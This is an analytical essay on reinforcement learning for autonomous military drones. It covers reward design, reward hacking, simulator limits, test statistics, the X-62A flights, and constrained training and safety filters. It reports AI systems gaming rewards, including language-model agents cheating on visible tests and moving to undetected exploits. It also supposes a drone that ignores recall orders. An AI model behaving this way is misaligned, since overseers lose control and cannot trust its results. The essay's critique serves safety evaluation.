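Fu and Yang argue that a single policy has difficulty balancing speed against survival, so they train three policies on different versions of the reward. The cruise specialist learns only from the navigation term, with no threat penalties. The stealth specialist uses a balanced version of the whole reward and also receives a prediction of the opponent's next position. The breakthrough specialist is for a drone that opponents have already locked on to, and its reward heavily penalises continuous exposure.

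A number called the advantage decides which specialist controls the drone:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy, and V is the average expected return from that state under the policy. The advantage therefore measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. At each step, the drone takes the action with the largest advantage across the three specialists' lists. Fu and Yang interpret a large advantage as confidence, and like that nobody has to write switching rules. Dividing the task also gives each specialist a simpler problem to learn, and it helped in Fu and Yang's simulations.

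But each specialist's advantages are in the units of its own reward, and nothing makes those units comparable. In this invented example, an opponent is straight ahead, and each advantage is the value of a move minus the average value of the three moves.

| Move | Cruise value | Cruise advantage | Stealth value | Stealth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 60 | +8 | −20 | −4 |
| Left | 48 | −4 | −14 | +2 |
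| Right | 48 | −4 | −14 | +2 |

The cruise specialist has the largest advantage, +8, so the drone flies towards the opponent. If all the cruise specialist's rewards were divided by ten, it would fly exactly as before on its own, but its largest advantage would be only 0.8, so the stealth specialist would take over and the drone would turn. The relative scale of the three rewards still determines how the drone trades safety against speed.

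Another problem is that the cruise specialist's reward ignores threats, so its advantages should be the same whether or not an opponent is ahead. The drone therefore avoids the opponent only if another specialist produces a larger advantage, and nothing in the cruise specialist's training makes that happen at the right moment.

Taking the maximum also discards the stealth specialist's −4 for flying ahead. *Towards Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Common Sense* (2018) likewise objects to picking the largest of several learned values, because the lower ones may matter too.

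Fu and Yang report that the cruise specialist was in control most often and the breakthrough specialist least often, and they take this as a sign that the drone avoids danger. The same pattern could also appear if the cruise rewards were scaled too high. Rescaling one specialist's rewards and repeating the tests would help distinguish the two explanations, but they don't report doing so.

Another gap in their published switching formula is that it compares advantages without subtracting the average. Their type of network calculates Q as V plus the advantage minus the average advantage, so adding 50 to every advantage of one specialist leaves its Q-values unchanged and gives training no error to correct. That specialist could then take control because of an arbitrary constant. The program may subtract the average first, as the table does. Using the literal definition of advantage wouldn't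 solve the problem, because if a policy always takes its best action, V equals the value of that action, so every specialist's largest advantage is zero and they all tie.

### Adding up separately learned values

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also split an agent into parts with separate rewards, but in their method each part supplies its Q-value for every action and a central arbitrator picks the action with the highest sum. A large negative value from one part therefore counts against an action that another part favours. The scale of the rewards still affects the choice. In the table above, the sums are 40 for flying ahead and 34 for turning, but turning has the higher sum once the cruise rewards are ten times smaller.

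Russell and Zimdars found that the result also depends on how each part learns. Q-learning, the method used on the grid, updates each part's estimates as if the next action will be the best one for that part's own reward. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action the whole agent takes next. The combined policy is optimal for the summed reward with Sarsa but not with separate Q-learning.

A drone with two value estimates, one for the goal and one for safety, shows the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa. The drone can go on, retreat or wait. Going on is worth 10 for the goal and nothing for safety, and retreating is the reverse. With Q-learning and a discount factor of 0.9, each estimate puts waiting at 9, because it assumes that the best move for its own objective comes next. Waiting therefore scores 18 in total against 10 for either move, and the drone waits forever. With Sarsa, the estimates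 account for the further waiting that follows, so the value of waiting falls and the drone moves. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* calls the Q-learning error an "illusion of control", citing Russell and Zimdars.

Fu and Yang's specialists use forms of Q-learning. If they follow the standard update, the cruise specialist estimates the value of each step as if it will fly the rest of the route, even though the stealth specialist may take over a moment later.

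*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan et al., 2022) proves that the weighted values of the reward terms add up exactly to the value of the composite reward when all of them are computed for the same policy. A designer can therefore train one policy on a composite reward and still see what each term contributes. In the three-choice example with a loss penalty of 130, the direct route is worth 69.73, which is 82.22 for the goal minus 12.49 for the risk of loss. The detour is worth 70.96, which is 73.22 minus 2.26. By taking the detour, the drone gives up 9.0 points of expected goal reward to avoid 10.2 points of expected loss penalty.

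In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) tested what happens when modules' reward scales don't match. Their agent is a rabbit on a grid that has to find food and avoid a wolf, with a separate module for each task. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, the agent that added Q-values scored worse. They also cite a proof by Bhat and colleagues that, with three or more actions, no rule for combining modules' preferences can meet a set of reasonable conditions, which include ignoring the modules' scales and not letting one module always decide.

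Their solution is an arbitrator that uses its own reward to learn which module to follow in each situation. It performed as well after the rescaling as before. But someone still has to choose the arbitrator's reward, which is 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. Compared with an ordinary step, a meal gains half a point and a fatal meeting loses half a point, so one meal makes up for one death. That is tolerable for a rabbit that reappears after the wolf eats it, but the same reward for a drone would mean trading one aircraft for one mission.

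Selmonaj and colleagues use a similar arrangement in simulated air combat, where a separately trained commander policy chooses between a fighting policy and an escape policy. A reviewer can at least look in one place, the commander's reward, for the trade-off between losing the aircraft and completing the mission.

### Leaving the choice to a commander

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the scores separate for longer. Training produces a range of policies, ideally all those that can't do better on one objective without doing worse on another, a set known as the Pareto front. A person then chooses among them. For the drone, with a middle route added, the choice might look like this:

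| Policy | Arrivals per 100 flights | Aircraft lost per 100 flights | Steps to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Middle route | 93 | 7 | 20 |
| Detour | 98 | 2 | 30 |
| Stay home | 0 | 0 | None |

A commander could choose the detour for routine photographs and the direct route when the photographs would be useless after 15 steps. The commander could make either choice without retraining the drone or knowing what a loss penalty of 114 means.

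The table also contains a middle route that a weighted sum can't make the best choice. Suppose a reward gives *a* points for each percentage point of survival and subtracts *b* points for each step, without discounting. The middle route beats the direct one only if 3a is more than 10b, and beats the detour only if 10b is more than 5a. No positive weights satisfy both conditions. Yet a commander who needs the drone to arrive within 20 steps, with the best possible chance of survival, would choose the middle route. More generally, Skalse and Abate show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward number that depends only on the current step can't express most multi-objective tasks, or most tasks that involve an attitude to risk.

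*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes a related argument about language models. Training fixes one set of weights on the objectives, but the right trade-off may differ between users or change over time, so choosing the weights when the model is used can be better. Fixing them early is harmless only if the different weightings lead to the same best choice. In the three-choice example, loss penalties of 130 and 4,000 lead to the same best choice, but lowering the penalty from 130 to 100 changes it.

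The main drawback is the number of policies. Four reward terms have three independent ratios, and trying five settings of each would give 125 policies to train and test. A single network that takes the weights as an input would save training, but someone would still have to check how it flies at each setting. The table also omits any harm that nobody measured, and a commander has to trust figures that come from a simulator. If the real detour lost 12 aircraft in 100 instead of the simulated 2, the table would make it look safer than the direct route when it was more dangerous.

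### Policies that exploit the score

A policy can also score well without doing what the designer wanted, a failure known as reward hacking or specification gaming. Bista gives the example of a drone that earns reward for radio coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. The same failure could occur in a penetration mission if the policy were rewarded for a stand-in, such as time near the target, instead of a usable photograph.

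*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests whether a robot will learn to exploit a deliberate loophole. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and its sensor counted the cell as clean either way. After training on the sensor's score, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 and delivered no dirt to the bin. Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt or ending with dirt still on board, and drew half of each training batch from demonstrations of proper cleaning. The robot again scored 23, but it stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four pieces. The penalty worked because Osei already knew which behaviours to penalise, and the demonstrations may account for part of the improvement.

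Penalising known exploits is less effective when others escape detection. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) trained language models on rewards with deliberate loopholes. Under standard training, the models often exploited these loopholes. When the researchers penalised the exploits they could detect, the models shifted to undetected ones.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, includes a case closer to combat. In a 2019 project based on the game StarCraft II, units earned reward for damaging opponents, some of which had shields that recovered over time. The units learned to let the shields recover and damage them again instead of finishing the fight. Replacing the reward formula with a human judge doesn't necessarily help. In an older experiment from the same collection, people watched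 a robot arm on a screen and judged whether it had grasped an object. The robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to have grasped the object.

Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns language models, which differ greatly from a flight policy. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence from two earlier studies of reward hacking as consistent but weak. The problem may also be shrinking, since Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic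 models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

Bad behaviour can also come from too little training rather than a faulty reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a teaching exercise in which an agent on a grid earns a reward for falling into a pit. At a reward of 20, jumping into the nearest pit is the best policy, and the agent learned it in all ten training runs. At a reward of 5, the agent also sought out the pit, but only because it hadn't trained enough to find something better. The exercise's designers at first mistook this second case for reward hacking too. They could distinguish the cases because the grid is small enough to calculate the best policy exactly, which is impractical in a simulator with continuous movement and several opponents. There, the designer has to record arrivals, losses and rule violations separately from the reward, as Bista recommends, and check whether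 they improve when the reward does.

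## The simulator, the test results and flight on real aircraft

Simulator tests can record arrivals, losses and rule violations only for events that the simulator contains, and the policy can learn only from those events. If no airliner ever crosses the drone's path in training, a penalty for flying too close to one never applies, so it can't teach the drone to keep clear. Choosing what to simulate is therefore part of designing the policy, as is choosing the reward's terms and weights.

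### A flat world with five opponents

Fu and Yang call their simulation platform "high-fidelity", but the same sentence names only the computer's processor and graphics card, which don't affect how closely the model matches real flight. The simulated world is a flat square, 10 km on each side. The drone flies at a fixed altitude, and five hostile drones patrol outside the target area. At each step, the program updates the drone's speed and position, within limits on speed and acceleration. The published equations leave out wind, terrain and fuel.

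The five opponents follow a fixed rule, patrolling until they detect the drone and then trying to intercept it. They move at 15 metres per second, while the drone moves at 25. They can detect the drone at 1.5 km, but its sensor reaches 2 km. The drone can therefore detect an opponent before the opponent detects it, and can outrun any opponent behind it. The same policy might do much worse against faster opponents.

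The policy's inputs include opponents' positions and speeds, with no term for measurement error. Fu and Yang describe the threats as only partly observable, but they don't explain what the policy receives when an opponent is beyond the drone's sensor range. If the policy still receives the opponent's exact position, it has information that no real sensor would provide.

The simulator has no civilians, other air traffic or recall orders. The policy has no input for a recall order, so a separate system would have to take control of the aircraft to bring it home. A simulated mission ends in success once the drone comes within 1 km of the target, whether or not it could take a usable photograph or fly back. The success rate therefore does not measure survival, because a real drone could reach that point and be lost on the way home.

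A simple simulator can still be useful. Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, argues that researchers learn more from a program they can change in days than from a detailed one that takes months to master. Search, an Air Force test pilot, considers copying one set of sensors exactly a losing strategy, because sensors and their software keep changing. But he warns that conclusions drawn from small-drone simulators would probably not hold for fast military aircraft, because their speed and manoeuvrability are different. Fu and Yang's results can help researchers compare learning methods within the simulated world, but not estimate how often a real drone would get through.

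### What 50 flights can establish

Fu and Yang tested five methods and reported 50 simulated flights for each. The plain learner is a single policy trained on the whole task. Swarm optimisation repeatedly moves a group of candidate routes towards the best ones found so far. The 95% interval in the table is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result.

| Method | Success rate | Successes this implies in 50 flights | 95% interval | Average exposure |
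|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists with prediction (the full method) | 88% | 44 | 76–94% | 0.24 |
| Three specialists without prediction | 80% | 40 | 67–89% | 1.15 |
| Game theory | 77% | 38.5 | Not calculated | 1.41 |
| Swarm optimisation | 69% | 34.5 | Not calculated | 1.87 |
| Plain learner | 64% | 32 | 50–76% | 1.56 |

Adding prediction produced four more successes in 50 flights. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about one comparison in three, so the test doesn't establish that prediction raises the success rate. The evidence that the full method beats the plain learner is much stronger. It succeeded in 12 more flights, and chance would produce such a gap less than once in 100 comparisons. The specialists alone succeeded in eight more flights than the plain learner, which is weaker evidence because chance would produce such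 a gap about once in ten comparisons.

Two of the success rates, 77% and 69%, can't come from 50 flights, because each flight is worth two percentage points. The text also gives the plain learner's rate as 64.5%, which differs from the table's figure and is also impossible with 50 flights. Every number in the table would fit 100 flights per method, so the stated number of flights may be wrong. Even with 100 flights, chance would produce the gap between 88% and 80% about once in seven comparisons.

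The exposure figures have a similar problem. The table presents them as the average number of exposures per flight, while the text gives the same numbers in seconds. Whole-number counts averaged over 50 flights would be multiples of 0.02, but 1.15, 1.41 and 1.87 are not.

Swarm optimisation's average exposure of 1.87 is also hard to explain if the unit is seconds. A hostile drone has to get from its detection range of 1.5 km to its attack range of 0.8 km before it can strike. Closing those 700 metres takes 17.5 seconds even if the two aircraft fly straight at each other at their stated speeds. Swarm optimisation failed on 31% of its flights, so if interceptions caused all those failures, the average exposure would be at least 5.4 seconds. The figure could still be right if most failures had another cause, such as leaving the permitted area, or if exposure meant something narrower than time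 within detection range. Fu and Yang don't break down the failures by cause.

Exposure fell by almost four-fifths when prediction was added, whatever the unit, which is a larger change than in the success rate. This may be the best evidence that prediction helps. To be certain, a reader would need to know how exposure was defined and how much it varied across flights, because a few long encounters can dominate an average.

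Fu and Yang also report that the prediction module is 80.2% accurate. It forecasts position and heading, which are continuous, so the accuracy figure depends on how close a forecast must be to count as correct, and they don't give that tolerance. They also describe two test settings, one with a fixed target and one where the target's location changes at random, but don't say which one the results table covers.

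More test flights would settle some of these questions. A researcher would need about 330 flights per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 88% and 80%, which is few compared with the tens of thousands flown in training. *BVR Sim* (2026), which describes an open simulator for air combat beyond visual range, used 960 test flights for each combination of policy and aircraft. With that many, the uncertainty on a rate of 80% is about 2.5 percentage points either way.

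Testing one trained policy on more flights doesn't show how much its performance depends on luck in training. In the lava experiment described earlier, results varied considerably between training runs that used the same reward. A fair comparison would require training each method several times from different random starts and testing every resulting policy. *BVR Sim* acknowledges that its results can't support a comparison of learning methods across several training runs, because only the totals survive.

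### When the aircraft and its sensors change

*BVR Sim* also tests whether a policy can move from one simulated aircraft to another. The researchers trained one policy only on a model of the F-16 fighter and another on five different aircraft, then froze both and tested each on all five. Each policy chose high-level manoeuvres, and a separate controller turned them into movements for the aircraft being flown. The researchers conclude that a frozen policy can keep useful behaviour across aircraft when each aircraft has a controller tuned to it. They explicitly do not claim to have found a policy that suits every aircraft.

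Separating the policy from the controller helps with differences in how aircraft respond to commands but does nothing about wrong information coming in. Search lists several sources of wrong information in real air combat: warning receivers can report threats that aren't there, infrared cameras can lose an object against a low-contrast sky, and an aircraft without satellite navigation gradually loses track of its own position.

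Random error can make a policy that looked safe in simulation unsafe in flight. Suppose a policy learns to pass 100 metres outside a detection circle, and its distance estimates have a typical error (one standard deviation) of 100 metres. It would never enter the circle with perfect information, but with normally distributed errors it enters on about 16% of passes, and the chance of entering at least once in five independent passes is 58%. If the training flights had included the same errors, the policy could have learned to leave a wider margin and take a longer route. The designers would have to know roughly how large the errors were, or train across a range of sizes.

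### Deception

Deception is harder to prepare for than random error because an opponent chooses it. Random errors in different directions partly cancel over a flight, but a false position signal can push the aircraft's position estimate the same way at every step. The opponent can also start the false signal when it will do the most damage.

Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, studied falsified satellite positioning in a simulated civilian task, where a drone had to reach a destination without hitting moving obstacles. They started with a policy already trained to tolerate disturbances, then exposed it to increasingly strong distortions of its inputs. At each stage, they also limited changes in the pattern of its temporal-difference errors. A temporal-difference error is the gap between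 a current value estimate and the target that training moves it towards, as in the Q-learning updates on the grid. They wanted the policy to adapt to stronger distortions without forgetting what it had learned from weaker ones.

The test used a kind of false signal that was absent from the policy's training. Under a fixed falsification, the adapted policy completed about 99–100% of missions at every traffic density tested, while the best existing robust method completed 20–24%. An ordinary policy with no protection did better than that robust method but considerably worse than the adapted policy. Training against one kind of disturbance had evidently made the robust policy perform worse under another. A claim that a policy is "robust" is therefore of little use unless it comes with a list of the disturbances the policy has been exposed to.

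Panda and colleagues also prove a limit on how much performance can fall under an unfamiliar attack. The proof assumes that the attack produces temporal-difference errors similar to those in the last stage of training, which nobody can check for an attack they haven't seen. The task was also easier than a penetration mission because the moving obstacles followed fixed paths and broadcast their positions, whereas hostile aircraft would try to hide theirs.

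### Opponents that adapt

A policy trained against an opponent that follows a fixed rule learns to exploit that rule, including habits that a real opponent could drop. In a simple abstract game, a drone chooses between two corridors, a defender guards one, and the drone arrives only if its corridor is unguarded. If the defender guards the north corridor 80% of the time in training, the learned policy always goes south. The game-theoretic choice is to pick each corridor with equal probability.

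| Defender's behaviour | Learned policy arrives | Random choice arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Same habit as in training | 80% | 50% |
| Notices the pattern and always guards south | 0% | 50% |

Learning scores far higher than game theory in tests where the defender keeps its old habit, but lower when the defender adapts. Fu and Yang compare the two methods against opponents that keep their old habits. They attribute the game-theoretic method's lower score partly to its assumption that opponents are perfectly rational, but that assumption protects the method when opponents improve. Their prediction module forecasts movements from patterns in past flights, so, like the learned policy, it is vulnerable to opponents that change their behavior.

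Researchers can make training opponents less predictable by letting them learn too, as Selmonaj and colleagues did when they trained their escape policy against their strongest fighting policy. This helps, but the opponents still learn in the same simulator and can't use anything it leaves out. Testing against opponents not used in training would at least show how much of the success rate depends on familiarity with the training opponents.

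### The X-62A flights

Learned policies have already flown real fighter aircraft, though in mock dogfights rather than penetration missions. The best-known flights were part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. In an earlier simulator contest, an AI agent beat a human pilot in all five rounds. The agent had not yet been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe (Washington Times, 2024), which it would have to follow in a real flight.

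The programme then moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly with safety pilots on board. It made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). The teams began with defensive manoeuvres and ended with close-range mock combat against an F-16 flown by a person. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these as the first such tests in the air. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*.

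Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory said who won. Fox Business' *Air Force confirms first successful AI dogfight* reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. The Debrief quotes James Valpiani, then commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, as saying that the learned agents broke none of the training rules.

That is an achievement for software trained largely in simulation, but 21 flights are too few to show that violations are rare. Even if all 21 had tested one unchanged policy, seeing no violations would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to 13% of flights. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights, and FLYING reports that engineers retrained the AI overnight and loaded the new version each morning. Each version therefore had less testing than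 the total suggests. The daily retraining also suggests that the simulator alone had not fully prepared the agents for flight.

The agents had an important advantage over a pilot in combat. Search explains that they received the opponent's state directly instead of working it out from sensors. That state may contain fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors can produce megabits of data every second. In a July 2026 interview with Aerospace America, Valpiani also said that the agents on the X-62A had "perfect" information. The flights therefore tested whether a learned policy could control a real fighter safely at close range, but not whether it could find and track an opponent trying to avoid detection.

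Later tests on the same aircraft have begun to fill that gap. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports for the Air Force that AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept real aircraft in April 2026. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, counts 27 intercepts over eight flights. Kohler doesn't give the number of attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated. The next upgrade will add a radar. The aircraft has also carried a safety filter, which completed all 14 of its test points with a human pilot in the loop, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026).

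### Combat beyond visual range

DARPA's successor programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), aims at combat between groups of aircraft too far apart for their pilots to see one another. At that distance, an agent learns about its opponent only through sensors and radio links. The programme description, DARPA's *AIR*, lists problems that earlier research had avoided, including integrated sensors, larger battles, changing conditions and deception. It also calls for simulation models that represent their uncertainty and improve automatically with more data. Flight results could then correct the simulator as well as the policy.

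In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had controlled an F-16 from the operational fleet, fitted with a kit that lets the pilot flip a switch to change between human and AI control. The pilot took off, handed control to the software and took it back to land. Agents on these aircraft must use the same sensors as a human pilot. Valpiani, by then the DARPA programme manager, told Aerospace America that all previous research had used some kind of simulation in place of what a pilot really experiences. That slightly overstates the difference, given the infrared tests in April, which the Air Force had not yet made public.

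The plan starts with dogfights, then moves to single opponents at increasing distances, and then to battles of two against two and four against four. At some point the agents will also face electronic warfare and simulated missiles. Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* reports that the expansion from single aircraft to several is planned for the next 12 to 24 months. DARPA intends to pass the finished agents to the Air Force's programme for drone wingmen.

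Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that mock dogfights between AI-controlled fighters within visual range had become routine by September 2026, and describes longer-range combat as the next step. Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that drone wingmen have since practised longer-range tactics in formation. Controlling a fast aircraft with a learned policy is no longer the main obstacle. When DARPA announced the July flight, Valpiani said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs in the confusion of modern warfare and whether people can trust it there.

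None of these accounts publishes a reward function, so outsiders can't run Knox and colleagues' break-even test on these agents either.

### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should first separate the failures by type. A drone that turns back, one that runs out of time and one that an opponent destroys all lower the success rate equally, but only the last is a lost aircraft. The count of lost aircraft should also include those lost on the return flight, so the simulator has to include a return flight.

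Testers should record boundary crossings separately, with the distance and time spent outside, because a flight that briefly leaves the permitted area may still count as a success. If a drone never crosses the boundary in 50 flights, its true crossing rate could still be nearly 6%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 flights without a crossing, and the result applies only to conditions that the simulator includes.

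Averages can also hide the worst flights. One policy might be exposed for one step on each of 100 flights, while another is exposed for 20 steps on each of five flights and never on the other 95. Both average one step per flight, but only the second ever exceeds the five-step limit used earlier. Reporting results for the worst 5% of flights would reveal the difference. Random test flights may miss rare failures, so a reviewer should also ask whether anyone deliberately searched for starting positions, sensor errors and opponent behaviour that make the policy fail.

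Engineers should measure each of these figures over several training runs, using both familiar opponents and disturbances and ones that were absent from training. They must also fly the same version of the policy that they tested. If they retrain it after the tests, as they did overnight with the X-62A, the earlier results apply to a different policy. A legal review of the weapon would depend on the same records.

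Recall needs a separate test because none of the measures above would reveal a drone that ignores an order to return. The simulator should issue recall orders at random moments, including some just before the drone reaches its goal. By then the drone has completed most of the flight and is only a few steps from the goal reward, so a policy that maximises reward would gain most by continuing. The reviewer should see how many orders the drone obeyed, how long it took to turn back and how far it flew towards the target before doing so.

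## Limits that do not depend on reward: budgets in training and filters in flight

Enough reward elsewhere can outweigh a penalty for leaving the permitted area, so the penalty doesn't guarantee that a drone stays inside. Tests only count how often it leaves. Engineers can state the limit separately from the reward in two ways. In constrained training, they set a budget for violations, and the training program looks for the penalty that keeps the policy within it. In flight, a safety filter checks each command before the aircraft carries it out and changes any that would break the limit.

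### A budget for violations

Researchers call the states, actions and rewards of a mission, together with the probabilities of moving between states, a Markov decision process. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second number at each step, the cost, and a budget for it. The program keeps the cost in its own account, where reward can't cancel it, and looks for the best policy that stays within the budget:

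maximise J_R, subject to J_C ≤ d

Here J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected average cost per step, and d is the budget. For a boundary, the cost could be 1 for each step outside and 0 for each step inside. A budget of 0.01 would then allow the drone to spend 1% of its steps outside.

Most training methods can only maximise a single number, so the program turns the constraint back into a penalty, but one that it keeps adjusting. The size of the penalty per unit of cost is the Lagrange multiplier, written μ here. Lee's route planner handled its fuel limit in the same way. After each round of training, the program applies this update:

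new μ = max(0, old μ + η × (average cost in the round − d))

The step size η sets how quickly the multiplier changes. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the budget and falls while the policy is below it, but never drops below zero.

In an earlier example, a drone spent two steps outside the boundary, at a penalty of 2 each, to avoid one step of exposure with a penalty of 5. If the flight lasts 100 steps, that drone is outside for 2% of them, twice the budget. With η = 50, the multiplier rises by 50 × (0.02 − 0.01), or 0.5, after each round. Once it passes 2.5, the penalty for two steps outside exceeds the penalty for the exposure, and the policy stays inside. If the designer later doubled the exposure penalty to 10, a fixed boundary penalty of 3 would be too small, but the multiplier would keep rising until it passed 5. The designer only has to set how much crossing is acceptable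 and doesn't have to guess the penalty that achieves it.

The multiplier doesn't stay above 2.5, though, because the average cost is zero while the policy stays inside. The multiplier then falls by 0.5 per round until crossing again scores higher than staying inside. Over many rounds, the multiplier stays close to 2.5 and the policy crosses in about half of them, which uses up the 1% budget exactly. Depending on when the designer stops training, the finished policy could cross on every flight or on none.

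Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation*, describe the sensitivity of these updates as an open problem. They use the method to train a simulated civilian drone to fly through a forest. A collision or a severe boundary violation has a cost of 1. Flying within a chosen safe distance of an obstacle has a smaller cost that grows as the gap shrinks, so the program can learn from near misses. One network estimates future reward and another future cost. The program scores an action as its reward advantage minus μ times its cost advantage.

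The table gives the share of test flights that reached the goal without a collision. Each row adds one component to the row above.

| Training method | 100 obstacles | 200 obstacles | 300 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 84% | 70% | 61% |
| Better processing of sensor data | 87% | 70% | 66% |
| Cost budget | 97% | 91% | 87% |
| Training in gradually denser forests | 97% | 95% | 95% |

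The unrounded rates are all multiples of 1/128, so each probably comes from 128 flights. If so, a rise from 66% to 87% would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons. The results show that constrained training made the drone better at avoiding obstacles, but they don't show that it kept the drone within a stated limit, because Zhang and colleagues publish neither the budget nor the average cost of the finished policy. The reward also still contained a penalty of 50 for each collision.

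### What an average allows

A budget based on an average can hide the worst flights. A drone could spend the whole of one flight in a hundred outside the boundary, perhaps over a town or in another country's airspace, and still meet a limit of 1% of time outside. A drone can also lower a per-step average without spending any less time outside. If it spends two steps outside on a 100-step flight, circling inside for another 100 steps halves the average.

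The designer could instead assign a cost of 1 to any flight that leaves the area. That closes both loopholes, but a budget of 1% would still allow one flight in a hundred to cross, for any length of time. A budget of zero would forbid crossings, but then the multiplier could never fall, because the average cost can't be less than zero. Every accidental crossing during training would raise the multiplier, and the drone might eventually learn to stay at home, as it does when the loss penalty is too large.

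Once training ends, the multiplier stops changing, and nothing on the aircraft enforces the budget. If stronger winds or a new opponent make crossings more common, the policy exceeds the budget.

### Checking each command

A safety filter runs on the aircraft. Its designers start by defining a safe set, the situations in which the aircraft is within the limit and can stay within it. They describe this set with a barrier function, h, which is positive inside it, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a drone that can stop quickly, h can simply be the distance to the geofence.

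The filter then limits how quickly h may shrink. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the rule for a system that acts in steps, which amounts to

h after the step ≥ (1 − a) × h before the step

where a is the largest fraction of the distance that the drone may use up in one step. Suppose a is 10% and the drone is 200 metres from the fence. It must be at least 180 metres away after the step, so if the policy commands it to close by 25 metres, the filter cuts the move to 20. On the next step it may close by 18 metres, and then by 16.2. If the policy keeps pushing, the drone is still about 70 metres from the fence after ten steps and 24 metres after twenty. It gets ever closer without crossing. Commands to fly away from the fence or along it pass unchanged, and so does a command to close by 15 metres.

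The reward doesn't appear in this rule, so if the goal were 30 metres beyond the fence, the filter would make the same cut whether the bonus for reaching it were 100 or a million.

The fraction a still involves a trade-off. At 10%, the filter alters a command to move 25 metres closer to the fence whenever the drone is within 250 metres of it. At 50%, it does so only within 50 metres. A small fraction therefore makes much of the permitted area harder to use, while a large one delays the correction, which then has to be sharper.

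### Why an aeroplane needs a backup manoeuvre

A small helicopter-like drone can obey the 10% rule by slowing to a hover, but an aeroplane that slows too much stalls and falls. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in simulation. The first filter used a barrier function based on the aeroplane's position and velocity. Acceleration and pitch affect the velocity directly, but rolling only tilts the aeroplane, which then begins to turn. The filter's calculation therefore gave rolling no value, so the filter never used it and, at the geofence, commanded the aeroplane to stop in mid-air.

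Molnar and colleagues then built a barrier function that included the rate of turn. With it, the simulated aeroplane climbed and turned left to avoid another aircraft, then turned right and flew along the geofence.

An aeroplane can also be inside the fence but unable to avoid crossing it. The radius of a level turn is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 100 metres per second and a bank of 45 degrees, the radius is about 1 km, so an aeroplane flying straight at the fence from 800 metres away can't turn in time at that bank angle, even though it hasn't yet broken the limit. At twice the speed, the radius would be about 4 km. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes the situations in which every limit currently holds from the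 smaller set in which the aircraft can still keep them. A filter has to keep the aircraft in the smaller set.

Calculating that set in advance is usually too hard for a real aircraft. Designers can instead choose a backup manoeuvre, a fixed escape that the aircraft could begin at any moment. The filter repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow in this manoeuvre from its current position. As long as the whole path stays within the limits and ends somewhere the aircraft can remain safely, it can still escape safely.

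In the simplest design, the filter switches entirely to the backup manoeuvre when the way out is about to disappear. The Guardrails filter, which *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes, blends the two commands instead:

command sent = (1 − b) × pilot's command + b × backup command

The backup's share is b = e^(−βh), where h is the smallest margin along the predicted escape path and β is a constant the designers choose. With β = 1, b is 5% at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1 and 100% at zero. The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction is shorter.

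### The Guardrails flights

The team tested Guardrails on the X-62A in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024 and published the results in March 2026. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits.

| Limit | What the pilot tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
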